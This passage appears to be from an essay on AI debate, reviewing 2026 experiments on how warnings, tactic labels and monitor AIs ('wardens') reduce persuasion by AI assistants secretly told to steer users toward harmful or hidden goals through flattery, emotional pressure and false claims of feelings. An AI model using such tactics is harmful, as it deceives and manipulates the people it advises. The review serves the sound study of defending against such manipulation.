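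Discounting a feeling is harder than rejecting a fact. If the closet was empty, the paint explains nothing, and the reader knows to give it no weight. If fear has made the street seem more dangerous, the judge has to work out by how much. Suppose the evidence supports an estimate of two extra assaults a year, and the scene has raised the resident's estimate to ten. The resident can learn from a call-out that ten is too high, but not how far to lower it. Lowering it to six leaves half of the effect in place, and lowering it to zero ignores a real danger. With Bob's figures, the resident would have a basis for choosing the new estimate.

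The fire experiments suggest also offering a replacement explanation, which nobody seems to have tested on emotional appeals. The paint and gas kept their influence because they explained the fire. Alice's scene similarly explains why the resident feels uneasy about the plan, and Bob could offer another explanation: "That walk worries you because she is alone at one in the morning, and it would worry you even with every lamp lit." The resident could then still feel the fear without treating it as evidence about the lamps.

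Bob could also answer Alice's unanswered question, "Who will see her?" Her picture of an empty, dark street suggests that nobody will. He might say, "The night bus stops at the end of her street, and the lamps at the stop and the crossing stay on. The driver and the other passengers will see her." This replaces the empty street with a different scene, much as the gasoline-soaked rags replaced the closet.

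Bob needs a separate alternative explanation to answer the party appeal. Alice said that every council member from the resident's party opposes the plan, which may be true. The resident needs an explanation for that, and the obvious one is that the plan is bad. If the voting record supports it, Bob can offer another: "They voted against the whole budget, and this plan was one line of it. None of them spoke about the lights." The justification that outperformed denunciation in the campaign experiments may have worked in a similar way, by giving voters a reason for the governor's pardon other than softness on crime.

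A plausible alternative explanation works even if it is false. The students who read about the rags had no way to check that detail, yet they accepted arson as the cause as readily as people who had never heard of the paint. Alice could use the same method against Bob's honest evidence by suggesting that assaults stayed level in the trial districts only because frightened residents stopped going out. The judge would need to ask her for evidence of that too.

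## Neutral warnings to people talking with a manipulative AI

Bob wants to win, so a judge has reason to doubt whatever he says about Alice's tactics. Four experiments from 2026 tested warnings from a notice, an on-screen label or a second AI with no side in the argument. In each, a person talked alone with an AI that was trying to influence them, so the setting resembles consultancy more than debate. They still give the best indication of how well a warning about an AI's manipulation works when the listener has no reason to distrust its source. All four are reported in preprints, which may not be peer-reviewed.

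### A general warning before the conversation

The least specific of these warnings was a short paragraph that people read before talking with the AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested it in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The paragraph explained that AI chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted "to persuade or manipulate", and may emphasize one side of an issue. A control group read no warning.

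In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each participant's opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant started near the middle.

Without a warning, opinions moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 in the AI's direction. Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced this movement by 48 percent, with a confidence interval from 37 to 60 percent. The neutralized share, N, is therefore about 0.5 if participants' own earlier answers are the baseline. The general warning's effect was modest in absolute terms, at 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 points in the second, where it just missed statistical significance.

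The percentage may understate how much the warning protected people. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, and the AI usually argued in the direction of the milder answer. So some of the 8.4 points would have appeared without any persuasion, and no warning could have removed them. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that the raw movement is not a clean measure of persuasion, though the comparison between warned and unwarned people is.

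In the housing experiment, the researchers also randomly assigned the AI to use either facts or emotional appeals. They do not report a direct test of whether the warning worked better against one than the other. They did check whether its effect varied across all 32 combinations of topic, style of appeal and type of warning, and found no significant variation. But only two of those 32 results come from the comparison of facts with emotion, so the check could easily have missed a difference. There is no sign that the warning worked less well against emotional appeals, but there is also no good estimate of the difference.

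Some participants in the second experiment read an additional sentence saying that the AI had instructions to persuade them to agree, or to disagree, with the question under discussion. They therefore knew which side the AI was on, as a debate judge does. The general warning reduced the movement by 3.2 points on its own and by 3.5 with the additional sentence. The margin of error on this 0.3-point difference is about 3 points either way, so knowing the AI's side could still help somewhat. Nobody read the additional sentence without the general warning, so the experiment can't show what it would have done alone.

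A separate preprint, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), supports the main result. The chatbot shifted people's attitudes by about 13 points, and telling them that they were talking with an AI made no real difference. Telling them that its purpose was to persuade reduced the shift to 6.3 points. People who knew the purpose argued back more and rated the chatbot as colder. They also sent slightly more messages than the control group, so they didn't resist just by losing interest.

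*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) concludes that disclosures like those in its shopping experiment do not appear to be enough for people to recognize AI persuasion. Shoppers read that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside those products throughout the session. The paper suggests that shoppers may have noticed the label without connecting it to what the chatbot was telling them. If so, they may have taken the chatbot's reasons for buying the sponsored products as neutral advice. A resident could likewise know that Alice opposes the street-light plan and still treat the story about the daughter as information.

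Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's general trust in AI, which they take as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted. But none of their participants talked with an AI that was giving balanced information, so nobody knows whether warned people would have discounted that too. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think they might. Some of its 274 participants took a tutorial, rather than reading a warning, and played the part of an AI in training. Compared with a video on the history of AI, the tutorial lowered by 42 percent the odds that a chatbot would later persuade them. The chatbot succeeded less often in every task, including one in which it asked for donations to the charity Save the Children.

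### Naming tactics as the AI uses them

A general warning leaves people to work out for themselves when the AI is manipulating them. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that points out manipulation during the conversation. They analysed results from 488 of the Americans they recruited online. Each person rated how true eight statements were, then asked an AI for advice on a topic they had been doubtful and unsure about. The researchers had secretly instructed the AI to steer people towards a harmful goal. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

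After the AI's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice that the AI could be manipulative. The notice named the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social), and a short tutorial followed. From then on, a small tag appeared under every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it might be affecting the participant, and the hidden incentive it might serve. Participants could also open a summary of the whole conversation. The other 250 participants talked with the same AI without the notice, tutorial, tags or summary.

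Everyone sent between seven and ten messages and then rated the statement about their topic again. In the control group, belief moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the AI's goal. With DISARM it moved 3.3 points, 78 percent less, so N is about 0.8. The effect did not differ detectably among the eight topics.

DISARM identified tactics and explained how they work, as a technique rebuttal does, without giving people facts about their topic. This makes the result encouraging for Bob. But DISARM also revealed that the AI had a hidden incentive, whereas a debate judge already knows that Alice is trying to win. Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary only as a package, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A tag such as "emotional pressure" is close to a bare call-out, and the tags might have accounted for most of the effect or very little of it.

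The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers set up the AI, which they told to back off when a participant resisted. If DISARM led people to resist sooner, the AI may have backed off sooner, and some of the smaller shift in belief would then come from weaker persuasion. A debater who wants to win has no reason to back off when Bob resists. Smith and colleagues also note that harmful goals like these had produced unusually large shifts in earlier research, so their result may overstate what disclosure does against subtler influence. They measured belief only once after the conversation, in the same session.

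The tags were also based on information that a rival debater would not have. Before each reply, the AI planned which tactic to use, and DISARM took its labels from that plan. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but when two of them labelled the same 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. Bob also has only the transcript to work from. If trained researchers often disagree about which tactic a message contains, a judge may reasonably disagree with Bob about whether Alice's story was manipulation.

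With DISARM, people rated the AI as much less ethical and doubted its good intentions, but their willingness to act on its advice fell by less. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness averaged 3.2, compared with 4.2 in the control group. In a debate, this would resemble a judge who thinks badly of Alice but still leans towards her answer.

After these ratings, the researchers revealed the AI's hidden goal to everyone. Willingness to act on the advice in the control group then fell to 3.6, still higher than with DISARM before the reveal. So learning about the manipulation after the conversation had less effect than seeing it identified during the conversation, much as false information can keep its influence after a correction. Smith and colleagues didn't measure the belief again after the reveal, so this comparison covers only what people thought of the advice.

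### How people answered the AI

People who know an AI is manipulating them can tell it so, argue with its advice or carry on as before. Smith and colleagues sorted the 1,927 messages that DISARM users wrote into 16 strategies, grouped into five categories. The last column of the table gives the correlation between how often people wrote each kind of message and how far their belief moved towards the AI's goal.

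| What the message did | Example from a participant | Share of messages | Correlation with shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went along, or gave a brief reply | "Ok thank you, that could be helpful" | 40.5% | 0.28 |
| Argued with the content | "Provide citations." | 28.4% | −0.13 |
| Redirected the AI | "what are the other ways?" | 24.0% | −0.13 |
| Expressed doubt, unease or anger | "Interesting, I am not sure I believe you" | 7.0% | −0.22 |
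| Confronted the AI about its intent | "are you trying to manipulate me" | 4.6% | −0.08, not significant |

People argued with the advice about six times as often as they accused the AI of manipulation, even though the interface had just warned them about manipulation. The most common response was to continue without resisting. The people who did this most often also moved furthest towards the AI's goal.

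Confronting the AI was not reliably linked to people moving towards or away from its goal, but so few messages did this that a modest benefit would be hard to detect. The more often people confronted the AI, the less their ratings tended to change overall, in either direction. None of these correlations shows that a strategy worked, because people who are hard to persuade may also be quicker to object. The weak link between redirecting the AI and belief also disappeared in a second, rank-based analysis.

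Still, the messages suggest that a warning about emotional pressure might help by leading people to look harder at the advice and find a flaw in it, or ask for a source. The disclosure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also made people argue back more. If warnings work this way, a call-out depends on the listener having a question or objection to raise. A resident who knows nothing about lighting or crime may accept that Alice used a scare tactic but have nothing to ask unless Bob supplies a question. But Smith and colleagues didn't sort the control group's messages, so their data can't show that DISARM increased pushback.

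### Resistance without recognition

The study of AI Watchdog measured whether people noticed manipulation separately from whether they resisted it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recruited 150 Americans, who used an AI to plan a week in Paris and then to research a presentation on social media. The AI made ten scripted attempts to steer each person, using flattery, biased product descriptions, claims to have human feelings or memories, unrequested topics, and harmful advice. After each attempt, the person could accept or reject what the AI had favoured. They could also click a flag beside any message they thought was manipulative.

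Four groups of 30 people got help from an animated dog. In two groups, the dog explained the five kinds of manipulation before the tasks, and one of these groups also wrote an example of a manipulative message. In the other two, a second AI classified each message during the conversation. When it detected manipulation, the dog barked, named the suspected kind and asked a question about the exchange. One group could dismiss the question, and the other had to write a reply before continuing.

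| Help from the dog | Followed the AI's steer | Flagged manipulative messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning during the conversation | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning during the conversation, written reply required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning significantly reduced how often people followed the AI. In one task, the AI favoured a hotel with a higher price and lower ratings than its neighbour. Half of the control group chose it, compared with 13 percent of people who saw the dismissible warning.

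Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the required reply to protect people most. They suggest that writing it may have used up attention people needed to examine the AI's message, though they didn't measure attention. The two groups that saw warnings during the conversation did not differ significantly from each other, so the study doesn't show that writing made the warning less effective. The effect of the briefings fell just short of statistical significance and might reach it in a larger sample.

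Across the whole experiment, 80 percent of people never flagged a manipulative message, and none of the warnings significantly increased flagging. Although the dismissible warning had changed people's choices, it did not measurably improve their recognition of manipulation, and they reported no more of it afterwards than the control group did.

This doesn't fit well with the persuasion knowledge model, in which people first recognize a tactic and then discount it. A bark may make someone pause and compare two hotels without convincing them that the AI was manipulating them. The dog's question may also have worked like the accuracy prompts that helped inoculated readers judge headlines. Alternatively, people may have recognized the manipulation without the measures picking it up. Flagging was optional, and people who had just watched the dog object to a message had little reason to flag it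 themselves. With 30 people in a group, the experiment could also have missed a small rise in awareness.

Recognizing manipulation didn't guarantee resisting it either. People flagged the AI's claims to human feelings or memories 14 percent of the time, more often than any other kind of manipulation, but followed its suggestion after those claims 73 percent of the time. They flagged flattery only 4 percent of the time and followed the suggestion after it 77 percent of the time. These comparisons are exploratory, and the suggestions differed between tactics, so some may have been more attractive regardless of the tactic. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which shoppers who recognized that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

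In an AI debate, then, asking judges whether Alice manipulated them would be a poor way to measure a call-out's effect, because they might say no and still have given her story less weight. A more troubling problem is that if people respond to a warning without seeing what prompted it, a false warning may sway them too.

In the group with the dismissible warning, the dog reacted to about nine of the ten scripted manipulations and to about four of the 18 messages that had none in the script. These rates are close to those of the invented neutral monitor in the example of Bayes' rule. Judged by the script, about a third of the dog's warnings were mistaken. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report how often people followed the AI after manipulative messages but not after honest ones, so we can't tell from their results how much harm the false alarms did. Some of the control group would have gone along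 with the AI even without manipulation, but N is unknown because the study had no group that received the same suggestions without it.

### False alarms about honest advice

An experiment can measure the harm done by mistaken warnings only if some of its AI assistants are honest. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 participants each made four decisions with an AI's help: which candidate to hire, which files to share with a coding assistant, which business plan to present to a board, and where to invest. For each participant, two of the assistants were honest and two had a hidden goal that conflicted with the participant's task.

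Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send them a private note after each of the assistant's messages. The warden couldn't block or change anything. Its instructions were to send a note only when it saw evidence of manipulation, keep it to two or three sentences, and recommend one concrete action. It was a weaker model than the assistant and could not see the assistant's private reasoning.

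Assistants with a hidden goal got the decision they wanted 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent with one. The rate fell by 38 to 45 percentage points for the files, the business plan and the investment. For hiring it fell by only 19 points, which was not statistically significant.

The notes did more than name tactics. In one investment conversation, the warden told a participant that the assistant was playing down the importance of expected returns, confirmed that the participant's own calculations were sound, and advised sticking to them. This note combined a technique rebuttal, a topic rebuttal and a recommendation, so, as with DISARM, the experiment can't show which part people needed.

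Honest assistants also lost some influence. Among people helped by an honest assistant, the share who made the right decision was 8.6 percentage points lower when they had a warden. With about 120 such decisions in each group, that difference could be due to chance, but the transcripts show how a warden could do real harm.

In hiring, the warden too often mistook a discussion of candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the participant. After one participant expressed a preference for a candidate called Jordan, an honest assistant raised concerns about Jordan, and the warden described this as an effort to overturn the decision. An adviser with a good reason to doubt Jordan would have done the same. The text of the conversation shows that the assistant is trying to change the participant's mind, but it may not show whether the assistant's reasons are fair.

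In the investment task, the participants' goal was to find the fund with the best average return, and honest assistants recommended it. The warden sometimes wrongly warned that this advice was pressure. Some participants were already inclined to avoid the worst possible outcome, and the warnings strengthened that inclination and gave them a reason to ignore good advice they hadn't wanted to follow.

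The other two tasks went better. People with a warden were less willing to share a folder that an honest assistant needed, but they usually offered the specific files or text instead, so the work could continue. In the business plan task, the warden moved people towards the better option even when the assistant was honest.

A warden does more good than harm only if manipulation is common enough. Half of the assistants in this experiment were manipulative. If p is the share that are manipulative and every wrong decision is equally harmful, the warden's benefit outweighs its harm when 35.0p > 8.6(1 − p), or when p is above about 20 percent. Where nearly all advice is honest, the same warden would cause more wrong decisions than it prevented. It would need stricter instructions, and would then catch less manipulation.

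Wachowiak and colleagues also compared full notes with a fixed statement that the conversation was risky, but only in simulations where AI models replaced the human participants. Manipulative assistants succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could explain its concern. An explained warning seems to work much better than a bare one, at least for AI listeners, which matters because AI systems would do much of the judging in debate training. The AI listeners weren't a reliable stand-in for people, though, because they followed the warden's advice against manipulative assistants much more closely than the human participants did.

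### When the rival gives the warning

Suppose the organizers of the street-light debate add a monitor that prints a note under Alice's statement: "This passage describes one frightening scene and gives no evidence of how often such things happen." Bob could say the same words, but the judge would then hear them from someone who wants Alice to lose.

None of the four experiments varied who gave the warning. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, and they would probably trust a rival debater less at first. The two condemnations of Duncan Hunter's campaign advertisement suggest that the source can matter a lot, while the experiments on whataboutism suggest that it may matter little once fact-checkers have confirmed the charge. A judge might therefore accept a rival's warning if they can check it against the transcript, though nobody has tested this with an AI persuader.

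The warden raised false alarms despite having nothing to gain from them. Bob has a motive to raise more, so a designer should probably expect at least as much trouble as the errors in the hiring task suggest.

In a debate, Alice can also answer the accusation. The warden's notes were private, and the accused AI couldn't respond to the tags in DISARM or the barking dog. But some participants raised the possibility of manipulation themselves. One asked the AI whether it was being manipulative, was reassured, and replied, "Interesting, I am not sure I believe you". A single exchange can't show how well such denials work, and no experiment has compared a warning that the accused AI can answer with one that it can't.

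The right to reply could help honest debaters as well as manipulative ones, because mistakes in a warning go uncorrected if nobody can answer it. The assistant that raised doubts about Jordan might have kept its influence if it could have told the participant what those doubts were based on. If Bob accuses Alice of offering no figures and she then produces a reliable count of assaults on dark streets, the judge is better informed than before the accusation.

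Researchers have partly tested only one of these differences, which is that the judge knows both debaters are trying to persuade. In the disclosure experiments, people in the control groups could easily assume that the AI was there to inform them, and telling people otherwise cut its influence by about half. A debate judge already knows from the rules that the debaters are trying to persuade, so Bob's call-out has to add to whatever protection that knowledge gives. Orchinik and Rand found no detectable benefit from also telling people which side the AI was on once they knew that it might be trying to persuade them. In the interviews that Smith and colleagues held while designing DISARM, people were less interested in its explanations when the manipulation was already obvious to them.

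Naming the particular tactic could still help. DISARM did this and achieved a 78 percent reduction, compared with 48 percent for the general warning. But the two experiments used different AI models, topics and goals, so the gap may have nothing to do with the detail in the warnings. A direct test would give everyone the general warning and name the tactics for only half of them.

The listener's opinion may matter more than any of this. Orchinik and Rand's AI usually argued against what people already thought, and DISARM's AI pushed people towards statements they had rated as more false than true. In both cases, resisting the AI meant keeping an existing view. The resident who leans towards Alice would instead have to question their own view, and may find Bob's warning as unwelcome as the investment advice was to people who wanted to avoid risk.

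If a neutral warning works better than a rival's, the organizers could have a monitor point out the manipulation and let Bob concentrate on street lights. But people want help with AI systems more capable than any monitor they fully trust. In simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, even a weak monitor, or warden, gave most of the protection. Manipulative assistants succeeded 34.7 percent of the time with no warden, 13.5 percent with a weak one, and 10.8 percent with one as capable as the assistant. These figures again come from AI listeners that took the warden's advice unusually seriously.

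A monitor would also have power over the verdict. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call theirs "a second layer of persuasion" and argue that someone independent should audit it. If the monitor mislabels Alice's fair objection about safety as a scare tactic, the judge will have more reason to believe the accusation than if Bob had made it. Alice would need a turn to answer the monitor too.
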